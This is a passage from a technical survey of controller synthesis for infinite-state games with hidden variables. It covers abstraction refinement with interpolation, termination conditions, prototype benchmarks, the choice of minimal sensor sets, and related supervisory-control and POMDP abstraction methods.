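After every observation refinement, Dimitrova and Finkbeiner's program therefore searches the game with the new observable predicates and lists all the counterexample trees that are more detailed versions of the rejected one. Each of these trees contains at least one impossible trace, so the program can refine the moves by working backwards.

To see why, suppose that every trace in one of these trees were possible. Each trace would then have a real error path in the tree. The new predicates are observable, and all valuations in an abstract state agree on them, so any two of these error paths must agree on the new predicates until their actions differ. But the interpolants guarantee that for any choice of one error path per trace, two of the chosen paths differ on some new predicate before their actions differ.

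In the sorting machine, the six combinations of size and reading give six such trees. Take size 1 with a middle reading. An error after box 0 is possible, because an item of type 1 that weighs 4 produces these reports. An error after box 1 is impossible, and the program works backwards from it:

1. Just before the error, the type must differ from the chosen box. With box 1, this means "type = 0".
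2. For the machine to show a middle reading next, the weight must be at least 3 and below 6.
3. For the machine to report size 1 before that, an item of type 0 must weigh at most 2.

The last two conditions contradict each other, so no item can follow this path. The calculation gives the predicates "type = 0", "weight < 3" and "weight < 6", all hidden. The other five trees need no further thresholds. A program that does not simplify its formulas may also keep "type = box" or "weight ≤ 7", but the controller can win without them.

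The abstract game now has 14 predicates. When an item arrives, the abstract state contains four valuations:

- type 0, weight below 3
- type 0, weight from 3 to below 6
- type 1, weight from 3 to below 6
- type 1, weight 6 or more

Size 1 removes only the second of these valuations. Size 2 leaves only the second and the fourth. The weight reading then selects a single valuation in every case, and the controller knows the type.

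The hidden predicates also preserve the effect of the size report. After a middle reading, the abstract state contains "type 1" if the size was 1 and "type 0" if it was 2, although the observable predicates are the same in both cases. At the decision, the five knowledge sets of the original game correspond to four combinations of type and weight band, because the two knowledge sets with a high reading merge. This merge is harmless because both sets require box 1.

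The three hidden predicates alone would not have been enough either, for the same reason that adding "type = 0" alone did not help in the first abstract game.

Move refinement sometimes provides the missing observations as a side effect, because the conditions it computes may mention visible variables. This happened in two of the test games in Dimitrova's thesis, both protocols that stop two processes from using a shared resource at the same time. The two robot games needed interpolation. In the variant with a readable starting value, interpolation produced only one predicate about that reading, which was enough for the controller to win. When Dimitrova made y itself visible instead, the backward calculation generated more observable predicates about it than the controller needed.

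## Guarantees, termination and measured performance of the loop

Dimitrova and Finkbeiner combine the abstraction, the counterexample test and the two kinds of refinement in one loop. The loop stops when the controller wins the abstract game or when the solver confirms a counterexample tree.

```
P := the predicates in the definition of an error,
     and the predicate for whose turn it is
repeat
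    build the abstract game for P and solve it
    if the controller wins: return its strategy
    T := a counterexample tree of the abstract game
    if the tree formula of T has a solution: return T
    if some trace of T is impossible:
        R := predicates from working backwards along that trace
    else:
        R := observable predicates from localised interpolants
        list the more detailed versions of T in the abstract game for P and R
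        for each of them:
            add to R the predicates from working backwards
            along one of its impossible traces
    add R to P
```

On the sorting machine the loop solves only two abstract games, the one with eight predicates and the one with 14.

### What the loop guarantees

If the loop returns an answer, the answer is correct for the original game. This soundness theorem follows from two earlier results: a win in the abstract game carries over to the original, and a tree formula has a solution only if its tree is genuine. The proof does not depend on how the program picks new predicates, so a poor choice can make the loop slow or endless but cannot produce a wrong answer.

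The progress theorem covers a single round of refinement. After the program refines a spurious tree, the new abstract game contains no counterexample tree that follows the old one through the same or smaller sets of states. The environment may still win with a different tree, and there may be more trees than before because refinement splits abstract states. For this theorem, Dimitrova assumes that the program finds the localised interpolants it needs. If LILA returns none, the refinement aborts and the loop ends without an answer.

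Neither theorem implies that the loop ever stops.

### Why no algorithm solves every infinite game

A program with two whole-number counters, which it can increase, decrease and test for zero, can simulate any computer. We can turn such a program into a safety game in which the environment executes the program step by step, the controller has only one action, and the play reaches an error if the program halts. The controller wins exactly when the program never halts, so an algorithm that decided the winner of every such game would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This argument doesn't depend on hidden variables, so the problem is undecidable even when the controller observes the full state.

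Azzopardi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2025), in *Full LTL Synthesis over Infinite-State Arenas*, trace the difficulty to the same source. A synthesis program has to determine whether repeating some behaviour will eventually force the play into a given state, but many methods enumerate longer and longer paths instead.

For safety games with finitely many actions, it is harder to establish that the controller wins than that it loses. If the controller loses, a finite counterexample tree exists, and a program that checks all possible trees in order of size will eventually find it, provided the solver can decide the formulas. No such search can exist for games that the controller wins, because running both searches in parallel would decide every game, which is impossible.

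### What an endless run shows

Suppose two counters x and y start at 0. The environment increases both by 1 any number of times, then decreases both by 1 until x is 0. The play reaches an error if y is not 0 at that point. The counters are always equal, so the controller wins whatever it does. But the program works backwards from "x = 0 and y ≠ 0" to "x = 1 and y ≠ 1", then to "x = 2 and y ≠ 2", and so on. Each round rules out only one number of increases, and the environment wins the next abstract game by increasing the counters one more time, so the run never ends. The predicate "x = y" would end it at once, but the backward calculation only produces predicates that compare a counter with a constant.

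If the environment has a second route that leads to a real error, the controller loses the game, but the loop still never stops if the program keeps picking trees that use the counters. An endless run is therefore not evidence that either player wins. The completed rounds show only that certain trees were spurious.

Richer objectives lead to the same problem. Azzopardi, Di Stefano and Piterman (2026), in *sweap*, describe a game in which the controller can raise or lower a number x by 1. The controller must always keep x below 10 and must eventually switch to a second stage, which it can enter only if x is at least 0. In the second stage the environment may add any whole number to x, so it wins by adding 10. In the usual abstraction, however, the environment must also keep the predicates about x correct while the controller raises and lowers x. This requires an exact count, which no finite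 set of predicates provides.

The remedy is to let the controller choose the truth values of these predicates. The approximation then favors the controller, so a controller that loses the abstract game also loses the original one, and the environment can win by adding 10 without keeping count.

### A sufficient condition for termination

The loop must stop if all the predicates it could ever need come from a finite supply. Dimitrova and Finkbeiner express this through regions, which are sets of states that formulas can describe. Dimitrova gives the condition in slightly more general form. It requires a finite family of regions such that

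- the initial states, the error states and the states of each player form regions
- unions, intersections and differences of regions are regions
- for every region, the states from which the environment can move into it form a region, and so do the states from which a given action can lead into it
- some of the regions are observable, including one for each value of an output
- if two histories both end in an error or a dead end and look different at some step, an observable region contains the state of one history and not the other at that step or an earlier one.

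The predicates in the formulas for predecessors must also belong to the family, and the interpolation procedure must find an interpolant made of observable regions whenever one exists.

Closure under predecessors keeps the backward calculation inside the family. The game with two counters violates this condition because the predecessors of "x = 0" include "x = 1", then "x = 2", and so on without end. The last condition in the list does the same for observations. It sets a deadline for a region to separate the two histories, because the controller may have to act as soon as they differ.

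Under these conditions, every new predicate comes from the finite family, so abstract states can be split only finitely many times. By the progress theorem, an endless run would have to split them infinitely often, so the loop terminates.

The family does not have to be given to the program in advance. If the observable regions compare single variables with whole numbers between −m and m, the version of LILA that gradually raises its bound reaches m if necessary, so the loop terminates. This covers timed games, whose states include clock values, if the designer has fixed a finite set of such comparisons as the controller's observations.

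Every finite game has suitable regions, because it has only finitely many sets of states. The sorting machine is finite if its second sensor shows only the words low, middle and high, but in the thesis the sensor can show any number in the right band. An item of type 1 that weighs 4 may appear as 3.2 or as 3.7. The two histories look the same until the reading appears, and both end in an error if the controller chooses box 0. Finitely many regions cannot separate every such pair of readings, so the last condition fails. The loop still stops after one refinement, because the controller never has to tell 3.2 from 3.7, which shows that the condition, though sufficient, is not necessary for termination.

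### Four experiments with a prototype

The 2008 paper contains no measurements. For her thesis, Dimitrova tested a prototype on four infinite-state games, using one core of a 2.53 GHz processor.

In Bakery, two processes take numbered tickets before they enter a critical section, the part of a program that only one process may execute at a time. The ticket numbers can grow without limit. Process A follows Lamport's protocol. For process B, the controller chooses one of three ways to set B's ticket and decides when B may enter. The two processes must never be in the critical section at the same time, and B must get its turn within a bounded number of A's steps. The controller sees A's ticket only when B is running, and never sees A's position in its program.

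Fischer is a similar problem in real time. The processes coordinate through a shared lock variable and carefully chosen delays, and the controller has to pick 1 or 2 as the bound for each of B's delays.

In Robot, the controller can read y only at the start. In Sensors, the robot starts at x = 4 and y = 3, and a move north or south changes y by an unpredictable amount between 1 and 1.5. The controller gets the exact value of y after every second such move and an interval for y after the others.

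| Game | Rounds | Final predicates | Most abstract states in a round | Strategy found | Seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Bakery | 5 | 25 | 897 | memoryless | 10.98 |
| Fischer | 6 | 27 | 5,559 | memoryless | 18.58 |
| Robot | 16 | 30 | 1,158 | with memory | 31.48 |
| Sensors | 14 | 34 | 1,088 | with memory | 38.43 |

The program recovered the textbook solution for both protocols. In Bakery, the final predicates about tickets are that B's ticket is at most the value B last saw for A's ticket, and that each of these is positive.

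In Sensors, the refinement of observations found a threshold of 1.5 for the lower end of the sensor's interval. After one move south, y lies between 1.5 and 2, and the controller knows its exact value. If the robot went east at 2, it would hit the wall beside the passage, so it needs another move south. At 1.5, a second move south could take it to 0, where it would also hit the wall, so it must go east. Going east at 1.5 and south again above 1.5 is safe in every case.

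The table records the strategies that the program found, so a strategy with memory does not prove that the controller needs memory. In Sensors, the controller doesn't need memory because it can choose a direction from the current observation alone. It can go south while x is below 5 and the lower end of the displayed interval is above 1.5, and go east otherwise.

Dimitrova observes that the times follow the number of rounds rather than the size of the abstract games, because the program spends much of its time analysing counterexamples. This holds only roughly, since the average time per round ranged from 2.0 seconds in Robot to 3.1 in Fischer, although Fischer's largest abstract game had almost five times as many states. She attributes the difference in size between Fischer and Bakery partly to the program building each game on demand and reusing earlier results.

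She compares her tool with others by the kinds of games they can handle, not by running time. Alpaga and a second antichain tool, GAVS+, handle only finite games. SMACS was the only other tool at the time that combined infinite state spaces with partial observation, but it looks only for memoryless controllers. It also reasons only backwards, while proving that even the memoryless strategies in these games are safe requires forward reasoning about what the controller knows. She concludes that SMACS cannot find strategies for any of the four games.

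The four successes show that the loop can finish on infinite games with hidden variables, including some that the termination theorem does not cover. The theorem does not cover Robot, for example, because its visible starting value can be any number between 0 and 1. The four successes provide very little evidence about larger problems. Each game was tested at only one size, so the results do not show how the time grows with more processes or longer plays, and the worst case is exponential. The controller wins all four games, so the times never include confirming a genuine counterexample. Dimitrova also encoded the two protocols by hand, with known solutions and most of process B already in place, so the experiments do not test whether an engineer could start from an ordinary program, or how often the loop would fail on problems nobody had selected in advance.

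### Infinite-state tools from 2024 to 2026

More recent tools have much broader tests. *Issy* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2025) presents a program that solves infinite games by working backwards and uses acceleration to avoid endless enumeration. If the controller can reduce some distance to its goal at every step, and that distance cannot shrink for ever, the program determines that the goal is reachable without calculating each step. The sweap tool refines abstractions as Dimitrova's loop does, but it can also establish that a loop must end, for example because repeatedly lowering a number eventually takes it below any bound.

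Azzopardi and colleagues ran sweap and Issy on 266 problems in integer arithmetic, with a limit of ten minutes, four cores and 64 GiB of memory for each. Of the 200 problems that have a controller, sweap solved 165 and Issy 126. Of the other 66, sweap solved 58 and Issy 50. For these, Issy returns only a verdict, while sweap also constructs a winning strategy for the environment. The memory limit suits sweap, which needs at least 40 GiB in its default setting. Heim and Dimitrova had given each tool 4 GB in their own tests.

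Neither paper describes support for hidden variables. In Issy's grammar, a variable is either an input, which the environment sets, or a state variable, which the system sets, and there is no keyword for hiding a variable from the controller. Heim and Dimitrova compare twelve tools and groups of tools by their objectives, data types and support for infinite inputs and outputs, but not by what the controller can observe.

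Sweap's format has inputs, outputs and state variables. In its usual abstraction, the environment announces the truth values of the predicates about the state before the controller replies, so the controller can base its choice on any of them. For the sorting machine, these predicates would include "type = 0", which neither sensor reports.

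## Finding observations that are sufficient to win

The refinement loop chooses its own observable predicates, so a successful run also shows which sensor readings its controller uses. An engineer who is still designing the system may want this information more than the controller. If the existing sensors provide enough information to win, the engineer can ask which distinctions within their signals the controller needs, for example whether a clock has to show tenths of a second. If they don't, finer distinctions within their signals won't help, and the engineer has to find out which new sensor would let the controller win.

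### More observations never hurt, but they can enlarge the game

If a controller wins with some set of observations, it still wins when we add another sensor, because it can ignore the new readings. Histories that look alike with the new sensor also look alike without it, so the old strategy is still observation-based. Therefore, a controller that loses with a set of observations also loses with every subset of it. This holds in the real game, but in an abstract game, as we saw, an extra predicate can take moves away from the controller.

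Observing everything is still often a bad choice, because sensors cost money and k yes-or-no observations can split the controller's knowledge in up to 2ᵏ ways at every step. *Controllers with Minimal Observation Power (Application to Timed Systems)* (Bulychev, Cassez and colleagues, 2012) measured this growth on a model of a railway bridge. The game of knowledge sets had 5 states when the controller observed only whether the safety condition held, and 9,202 when it used every available observation.

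The growth has an upper limit in finite games. When the controller sees the full state, each knowledge set has one member, so a game with n states has at most n knowledge sets. The number of knowledge sets therefore tends to be largest when the controller sees only part of the state.

### Searching a list of available sensors

Bulychev and colleagues start from a finite list of predicates that the controller could observe, with a cost for each set of them. Their algorithm returns a cheapest set with which the controller wins. It works like this:

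1. Make every subset of the list a candidate.
2. Pick a candidate, build its game of knowledge sets and solve it.
3. If the controller wins, record the candidate as the best so far and delete all candidates that cost as much or more.
4. If the controller loses, delete the candidate and all its subsets.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no candidates are left.

For the sorting machine, interpolation produced the three conditions "size ≥ 2", "reading < 3" and "reading < 6". Suppose that each has cost 1 and that the controller always sees the stage of the round. If the algorithm starts with the most expensive of the eight subsets, the controller wins with all three conditions and then loses with each of the three pairs. These losses rule out all smaller subsets, so four games show that the controller needs all three conditions. An algorithm that starts with the cheapest subset has to solve all eight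 games.

The expensive-first order also lets the algorithm reuse the first game. Every knowledge set for a coarser set of observations is a union of knowledge sets from a finer one. Without "reading < 6", for example, the controller can no longer tell a middle reading from a high one after size 2. Its knowledge set is then the union of {(0, 3), (0, 4), (0, 5)} and {(1, 8), (1, 9), (1, 10)}, which contains both types. The algorithm can therefore apply the subset construction to the finer game of knowledge sets instead of the original game. Bulychev and colleagues prove that the controller wins the resulting game exactly when it wins the game built from scratch. The algorithm can also repeat this step, building each coarser game from the previous one.

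This matters most for timed systems, where operations on sets of clock values take a lot of computation. In the bridge model, two tracks merge, and each track has two signals before the bridge. The controller must never let two trains onto the bridge at once or stop a train for more than 2 time units. It can have a sensor at any of the four signals and a timer that shows when 2 time units have passed, so there are 32 possible sets of observations. The cheapest winning set consists of the timer and the sensors at the second signal on each track. When the second train to arrive reaches its second signal, the controller stops it for 2 time units and then lets it go.

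The prototype found this set with four different search orders. "Midpoint" picks the candidate whose result will eliminate the most others in the worse of the two cases. The numbers are averages, with the times taken over ten runs:

| Search order | Games built from scratch | Games built from an earlier one | Minutes with reuse | Minutes without reuse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Expensive first | 1 | 7.1 | 10 | 78 |
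| Midpoint | 5.3 | 2.7 | 33 | 63 |
| Random | 6.2 | 3.5 | 37 | 65 |
| Cheap first | 21.7 | 0 | 60 | 72 |

The cheap-first search never has a finer game to reuse, so the 12-minute difference between its two times must be chance variation. The gain for the expensive-first order is much too large to be chance, but this order requires solving the largest game first, which may be impossible in a bigger system.

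Two theoretical results limit the method. After several games, deciding whether any worthwhile candidate remains is NP-complete, and the prototype stores all the candidates explicitly. The list of candidates must also be finite, because if the controller may use any threshold of the form "x < 1/q" for a clock x, no algorithm can decide whether some finite set of these thresholds is enough. The proof uses a plant that simulates a program with two counters. A controller that acts in time steps of 1/k keeps this plant safe if the counters never exceed k, so a sufficient finite set of thresholds exists exactly when the counters are bounded, and whether they are bounded is undecidable.

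### Why there can be several smallest sets

In a second test by Bulychev and colleagues, boxes move along a conveyor in steps. Each step takes 1 to 2 time units to process a light box and 4 to 5 to process a heavy one. The controller must wait until a box is ready, then move it on within 3 time units. A light box is always ready by 2 time units and its deadline is never before 4, so the controller can safely move it between 2 and 4. For a heavy box, the safe interval is 5 to 7.

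The controller has to observe when a box arrives and whether it is heavy, and each of these predicates costs 1. It also needs a timer. A timer that measures single time units costs 3 and lets the controller move the boxes after 2 and 5 units. One that measures 2 units at a time costs 2 and lets it move them after 2 and 6. One that measures 3 units at a time costs only 1 and lets it move them after 3 and 6, which are also in the safe intervals. The algorithm returns the set with this last timer, which has the lowest total cost. Each of the three sets has three predicates and none would be sufficient without all three, so the sets would tie if all predicates had the same cost.

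### Computing the right moments and thresholds

An engineer often has no finite list of observations to start from, because a clock can be compared with infinitely many thresholds. Dimitrova extends her refinement loop so that it also computes the thresholds, using a method that she and Finkbeiner first published in 2012. She takes as given which clocks the controller can read and which it can reset.

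Her motivating example is a production line with two types of box and a robot arm for each. A box of the first type reaches a sensor 4 to 6 seconds after production starts, and one of the second type after 7 to 8 seconds. The sensor cannot distinguish the two types. Either type is ready for removal after 9 to 10 seconds and falls off the belt if it is still there some time after 11. The controller has a clock y that starts with production, but it cannot observe when the box becomes ready.

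The controller can win by checking whether the sensor detects the box before y reaches 7, and then using the matching arm at y = 10.5. Dimitrova calls "y = 10.5" an action point, because it gives the controller a moment to act, and "y ≥ 7" a decision predicate, because it determines which action to take. Any action point after 10 and before 11 is safe, so here too there is no unique smallest set.

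Dimitrova shows that a program cannot always find suitable thresholds among the numbers in the plant's description. In one of her examples, an item takes one of two routes, and the controller sees it arrive but not which route it took. The first route has three stages of 2 to 3 time units each, and the second has two stages of at most 2 each. Items therefore arrive after 6 to 9 time units on the first route and after at most 4 on the second. The controller can tell them apart with "y ≤ 4", but no number in the description is above 3, and thresholds up to 3 cannot distinguish an arrival at 3.5 from one at 7.

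### Two nested refinement loops

In Dimitrova's game for timed systems, the controller proposes an action together with a clock value at which to take it. It can also act at once, do nothing or reset its own clocks. The environment then runs the plant until the proposed moment comes or the controller observes a change. The controller thus has infinitely many choices, and the program cannot write one trace formula for each of them. It uses two loops instead:

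1. Fix a finite set of action points, which is empty at first.
2. Run the usual refinement loop on the game with these action points. Its new observable predicates are the decision predicates. If the controller wins, return its strategy.
3. Otherwise, take the counterexample tree that the inner loop has confirmed and test it again in the game where the controller may choose any moment.
4. If the tree is still genuine, the controller loses. If not, compute new action points that defeat the tree. For each new value c of a clock y, add the predicates "y ≤ c" and "y ≥ c", and return to step 2.

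The test in step 3 uses a formula with alternating quantifiers. In simplified form, for one delayed action, it requires that

for every moment c the controller could choose, there are values of the plant's variables that lead to an error.

If this is false, some moment c has no matching error and is a candidate for a new action point. But acting at c does not help if the environment can force an error before c. Dimitrova therefore extends the tree before building the formula, so that the branch for a delayed action also covers what the environment could do if the controller only waited.

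The inner loop also needs an adjustment, because it relies on the controller making an observation at every step, and a plant can make several moves that the controller does not notice. Dimitrova lets the environment insert idle steps anywhere, so that the controller learns nothing from the number of steps. She proves that this does not change who wins the game with fixed action points.

On the production line, the controller would lose the first game. With no action points, it can only be sure of acting at the start or when the sensor detects the box, and the box is not ready at either time. The loss is genuine without action points, but the outer test rejects it because the matching arm can be used safely at 10.5 seconds. With this action point, the controller still cannot tell which arm to use. The errors for the two arms occur only with detection times on opposite sides of the gap between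 6 and 7 seconds, and interpolation turns this separation into a decision predicate.

If the nested loops stop, they return either a correct controller or a valid proof that none exists with the given clocks. They may run forever, because timed control with partial observation is undecidable. They also return the first sufficient set of observations they find, without looking for a less demanding one.

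Sometimes the controller lacks a clock of its own rather than a threshold. In another of Dimitrova's examples, the controller must act exactly 1 time unit after a visible event. It can read a clock that has been running since the start but cannot reset it, so it would need a different action point for each time the event can happen, which is impossible for a finite controller. It could reset a clock of its own at the event and act when that clock shows 1.

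Dimitrova compared refinement with brute-force enumeration of observation sets and concludes that refinement has more potential, especially for systems that need fine distinctions. For example, allowing a threshold at every multiple of half a second up to 11 seconds on the production line gives 22 thresholds and 4,194,304 sets of them to enumerate. Using tenths of a second gives 110 thresholds. Testing only the largest set would avoid the enumeration, but the game would then have to track every threshold in it, while the controller above needs only two.

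### Designing a sensor after a real loss

Neither method so far can suggest a sensor that nobody has listed or a variable that the controller cannot read. *Abstractions and sensor design in partial-information, reactive controller synthesis* (Fu, Dimitrova and Topcu, 2014) addresses this case. Its sensor model has a formula for each variable that the environment sets, which defines when the controller can see that variable. The formula is "true" if the variable is always visible and "false" if it is always hidden. For an obstacle's position, the formula could require the obstacle to be within 2 units of the robot in both directions.

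The procedure has three steps:

1. Run abstraction refinement with the current sensor model. If the controller wins, no new sensor is necessary.
2. If the program confirms a real loss, replace every formula in the sensor model by "true" and run the refinement again.
3. If the controller still loses, no sensor can help. If it wins, collect the predicates from the second run.

Predicates about previously hidden variables show what a new sensor has to measure, and their constants indicate how precise it has to be. The set is sufficient because the strategy from the second run depends only on the truth values of the predicates in it, but it may contain much more than the controller needs. Every variable is visible in the second run, so any predicate that refines the moves counts as an observation, even if the controller could win without seeing its value.

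Fu and colleagues tested the method on the robot that gets the exact value of y only after every second step, now with two moving obstacles. The program started with 11 predicates and found a winning strategy after 17 rounds and 5.8 minutes, ending with 45 predicates and 2,516 abstract states. In a harder version, the robot could not see an obstacle in the other half of the room. Finding a winning strategy then took 21 rounds and about 30 minutes, with 60 predicates and 8,855 abstract states. Because the robot could win both games with its limited sensors, the tests covered only the use of existing signals, not the design of a new sensor.

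For the first game, Fu and colleagues note that the program found no predicate about the upper bound on y, so the robot does not need to track that bound. They also conclude that a sensor with one reliable decimal place would suffice because all the constants have at most one decimal place, but this does not follow. If the sensor rounds, a true value of 2.46 appears as 2.5 and seems to satisfy "y ≥ 2.5". Other predicates, such as one that compares the robot's y with an obstacle's, contain no constant. To check whether rounded readings suffice, the engineer would have to add the rounding to the model and solve the game again.

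### Sensors that would rescue the sorting machine

Without its size sensor, the sorting machine is a game that the controller really loses, and this procedure can analyse the loss. If every variable is visible, the controller wins as soon as the program adds the predicate "type = 0". An engineer who followed this result would install a sensor for the type.

The size sensor would also be enough for the controller to win, although it does not report the type. The weight reading already determines the type of every low and every high item, so a new sensor only has to separate the three items of type 0 with a middle reading from the two of type 1. It can group the other seven items in any way. There are 2,048 ways to divide the twelve items between two sensor outputs, ignoring the outputs' names, and 2⁷ = 128 of them let the controller win. Each of these sensors adds one bit, which is the smallest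 addition that could help. The procedure finds the type sensor because the error is a mismatch between type and box. It does not account for how much each of the 128 sensors would cost to build.

An engineer can still trim a sufficient set by removing each observation in turn and putting it back if the controller loses without it. One pass is enough because having fewer observations never helps the controller. For 45 predicates, this takes at most 45 games and leaves a set from which no more can be removed. Another set may still be smaller or cheaper, but a search for the cheapest subset would start with 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, candidates.

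### Sensors chosen for a good average

Recent work has made faster progress on a related problem with probabilities. In *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains*, Zvizdenco, Bosquetti and colleagues (2026) study systems in which every move has a known probability and the controller must reach a goal. They ask whether a limited number of different observations can be assigned to states so that the expected cost stays below a threshold. The general problem is undecidable, but it is NP-complete if the current observation determines the controller's action.

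In one example, a robot starts at a random square of a three-by-three grid and has to reach a corner. If it always sees its exact position, it needs 2.25 steps on average. It achieves the same average with two sensors, placed on the other two squares of an edge that contains the corner. The robot moves towards that edge until a sensor detects it, then follows the edge to the corner. By symmetry, two sensors on the other edge that contains the corner work equally well.

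A second example shows that the number of observations is a poor guide to their value. A robot stands on a line, one or two places to the left or right of its goal, and each attempted move succeeds with probability one half. If two observations reveal which side of the goal it is on, the robot needs 2 steps on average from one place away and 4 from two places away. If all four starts are equally likely, the average is 3, as low as with full information. Zvizdenco and colleagues give 4, but that is the value for the two farther starts. If the two observations reveal the distance instead, the best average is about 4.74 steps, even with memory. A robot without memory that moves at random needs 10 on average.

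Zvizdenco and colleagues report that their method runs about 100,000 times faster than earlier work and handles instances about 1,000 times larger. However, it bounds the expected cost, which is an average, so a robot can meet the bound and still fail in rare cases. A designer could exclude errors by making every error state a trap that the robot cannot leave, because the expected cost counts as infinite unless the robot reaches the goal with probability 1. This would not work for a controller that has to run forever, such as the one in the sorting machine, or for an environment with unknown probabilities.

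All these methods choose the sensors once, before the system runs. A controller could also decide during operation which sensor to consult next, for example to save energy. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) studies how hard it is to prove that a planner can do without some of its inputs. It covers only a fixed choice of inputs and leaves open the case where the choice depends on earlier observations.

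## Other ways to approximate a game with hidden state

Dimitrova's loop approximates a game by tracking what the controller knows about a set of predicates. Researchers in control theory, robotics and the verification of multi-agent systems have approximated other parts of such games. Like Dimitrova's, their approximations never overestimate what the controller can achieve, so a controller that works in the approximation also works in the original game. The methods differ in how much the controller can remember and in what a designer learns when they find no controller.

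### Overestimating the dangerous states

In supervisory control, a controller watches a plant and forbids some of its actions. It can forbid only the controllable ones, and the rest happen whether it likes them or not. Kalyon, Le Gall and colleagues (2012), in *Symbolic Supervisory Control of Infinite Transition Systems under Partial Observation*, compute such a controller as follows:

1. Start from the error states and keep adding every state from which an uncontrollable action leads into the collection. The result is the set of dangerous states.
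2. For each controllable action, find the safe states from which it leads to a dangerous one.
3. Forbid the action at every observation that fits at least one of these states.
4. Rule out dangerous initial states.

One of their examples is a factory that produces and consumes two kinds of piece. An error occurs if the factory is ready to consume pieces of some kind when ten or fewer of that kind remain. Once production stops, the factory may consume up to three pieces before the controller can intervene, so stopping is dangerous with 12 pieces or fewer. The controller sees the exact number of pieces of the second kind, so it forbids stopping at 12 or below. Its count of the first kind may be off by one, so it has to forbid stopping when that count is 13 or below.

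On an infinite plant, step 1 may never end. Kalyon and colleagues therefore use abstract interpretation, which replaces exact sets with simpler sets that contain them. They mainly use convex polyhedra, which are sets of points that satisfy every inequality in a list of linear inequalities. Widening compares two successive polyhedra and drops the inequalities that the newer one violates, on the guess that whatever has grown will keep growing.

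Suppose the error states are those with x = 0 and y ≥ 0, and an uncontrollable action lowers x by 1 whenever x ≤ y. The exact calculation adds the states with x = 1 and y ≥ 1, then those with x = 2 and y ≥ 2, and so on. After two steps, widening jumps to 0 ≤ x ≤ y, which is the exact result in this case, and the calculation ends.

Widening can also settle the game with two equal counters on which Dimitrova's loop runs forever. If the counters cannot be negative, the error states are those with x = 0 and y ≥ 1. Working backwards from these states with widening gives x < y, which excludes the start, where both counters are 0. But if y could be negative, there would be error states with x = 0 on both sides of y = 0. Any convex polyhedron that contains both sides also contains the start, so the program would count the start as dangerous and find no controller, even though the controller cannot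 lose this game.

The approximation can thus only enlarge the dangerous set, so the controller is always safe, though it may forbid more than it has to. No counterexample guides the refinement. If the controller is too strict, the designer has to choose a richer family of sets or a more careful widening strategy, and Kalyon and colleagues have only experimental evidence that the result will be good.

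Computing a controller that forbids as little as possible is an undecidable problem. With partial observation, there may not even be a single best controller. In a six-state example from the same paper, the controller can avoid errors by forbidding action a at one observation or action b at another. Each choice keeps a state reachable that the other cuts off, and allowing both actions leads to an error.

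For finite plants in which every state has exactly one observation, Kalyon and colleagues prove that their controller allows as much as the best memoryless one they knew of. But memoryless control is a severe restriction. In the sorting machine, a middle reading alone is not enough to establish that either box is safe, so the controller forbids both. The machine avoids errors by stopping at the first middle reading. If the designer also requires that some move always be available, no memoryless controller exists.

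Kalyon and colleagues extend the method to controllers that remember the last k observations. Two are enough for the sorting machine, because the size report comes immediately before the weight reading. If the belt could pause for any number of steps between the two, no fixed k would be enough, although one stored bit still would be. Another extension uses the whole run and computes its decisions while the plant operates. It gives the best control of the three in theory, but the SMACS tool implements only the memoryless version. *Decentralized Control of Infinite Systems* extends the approach to several controllers that each see part of the plant, again overestimating the set of states to avoid so that the calculation ends.

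### Letting an opponent choose the hidden state

Robots often operate around things that move at random, so it may be impossible to guarantee safety. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), each action has known probabilities for its results, and the agent sees only an observation of the state. Solving a POMDP exactly requires tracking the probability of every hidden state, and there can be infinitely many probability distributions over these states.

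Winterer, Junges and colleagues (2017), in *Motion Planning under Partial Observability using Game-Based Abstraction*, drop these distributions and merge all states with the same observation into one abstract state. In each abstract state, the agent picks an action, and then an opponent picks which of the merged states the action starts from. The result is a finite game with chance moves in which both players see everything, and existing tools can solve it.

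The opponent may pick a very unlikely state, or one that the history has already ruled out. The probability of success in the abstract game is therefore a lower bound on what the same strategy achieves in the POMDP. For an upper bound, Winterer and colleagues solve the problem for an agent that sees the full state.

In the sorting machine, the opponent would win at the first middle reading. It would wait until the controller had chosen a box and then declare that the item is of the other type. Splitting the abstract state by type would prevent this, but the strategy would then depend on the type, which the controller cannot see. This is the same mistake as treating "type = 0" as an observable predicate.

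Winterer and colleagues refine the game by adding history instead. In their setting, a robot has to reach a goal without meeting a vacuum cleaner that moves at random, and it can see the cleaner only when it is close. The abstract state can also store where the robot last saw the cleaner and how many moves have passed since then. If the last sighting was two moves ago, the opponent may now place the cleaner at most two moves from that position. Storing exact positions makes the game much larger, so a coarser version divides the room into regions and records which of them could contain the cleaner. These refinements never lower the guaranteed probability, but the designer has to choose them because the method has no automatic refinement loop. For the sorting machine, remembering the size report for one step would be enough.

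In the experiments, the robot starts in one corner of a grid and has to reach the opposite corner. The cleaner starts at the robot's goal, and the robot can see the cleaner from up to three cells away unless an obstacle is between them.

| Grid | Guaranteed probability | Upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4 × 4, open | 0.9556 | 0.9556 |
| 6 × 6, open | 0.9830 | 0.9970 |
| 10 × 10, open | 0.9914 | 0.9999 |
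| 40 × 40, open | 0.9921 | 0.9999 |
| 25 × 25 with 70 obstacles | 0.6210 | 0.9896 |
| Two rooms joined by a doorway | 0.5127 | 0.9999 |
| 4 × 100 corridor | 0.8343 | 0.999 |
| 4 × 100 corridor, with regions | 0.9799 | 0.999 |

The largest open grid that the exact solver handled was 5 × 6. The solver took 70 minutes to find a probability of 0.9945, while the abstraction guaranteed 0.9785 in less than a second. The upper bound for this grid is also 0.9945, so the robot loses nothing by its limited view and the whole gap comes from the abstraction. On a 6 × 6 grid, the exact solver ran out of memory. The abstraction handled grids up to 50 × 50, where it took just under an hour and gave 0.9921 again. At that size, even calculating the upper bound took more memory than was available.

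Without refinement, the abstraction discards the history, so the opponent can put the cleaner in front of the robot again after the robot has passed it. As a result, every 20 cells of extra corridor length multiply the guaranteed probability by about 0.967. With regions, the guarantee is 0.9799 for all four lengths tested, from 40 to 100 cells. Using regions raised the solving time for the longest corridor from 157 to 629 seconds.

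A low guarantee is harder to interpret. The robot in the two rooms cannot see through the doorway, and the bounds of 0.5127 and 0.9999 don't show whether crossing is dangerous or the opponent just has too much freedom. Adding two cameras raised the guarantee to 0.9978, but cameras change the problem, so we still don't know how well the robot could have done without them. The general problem is undecidable, and a safe enough strategy may exist even if the method doesn't find one.

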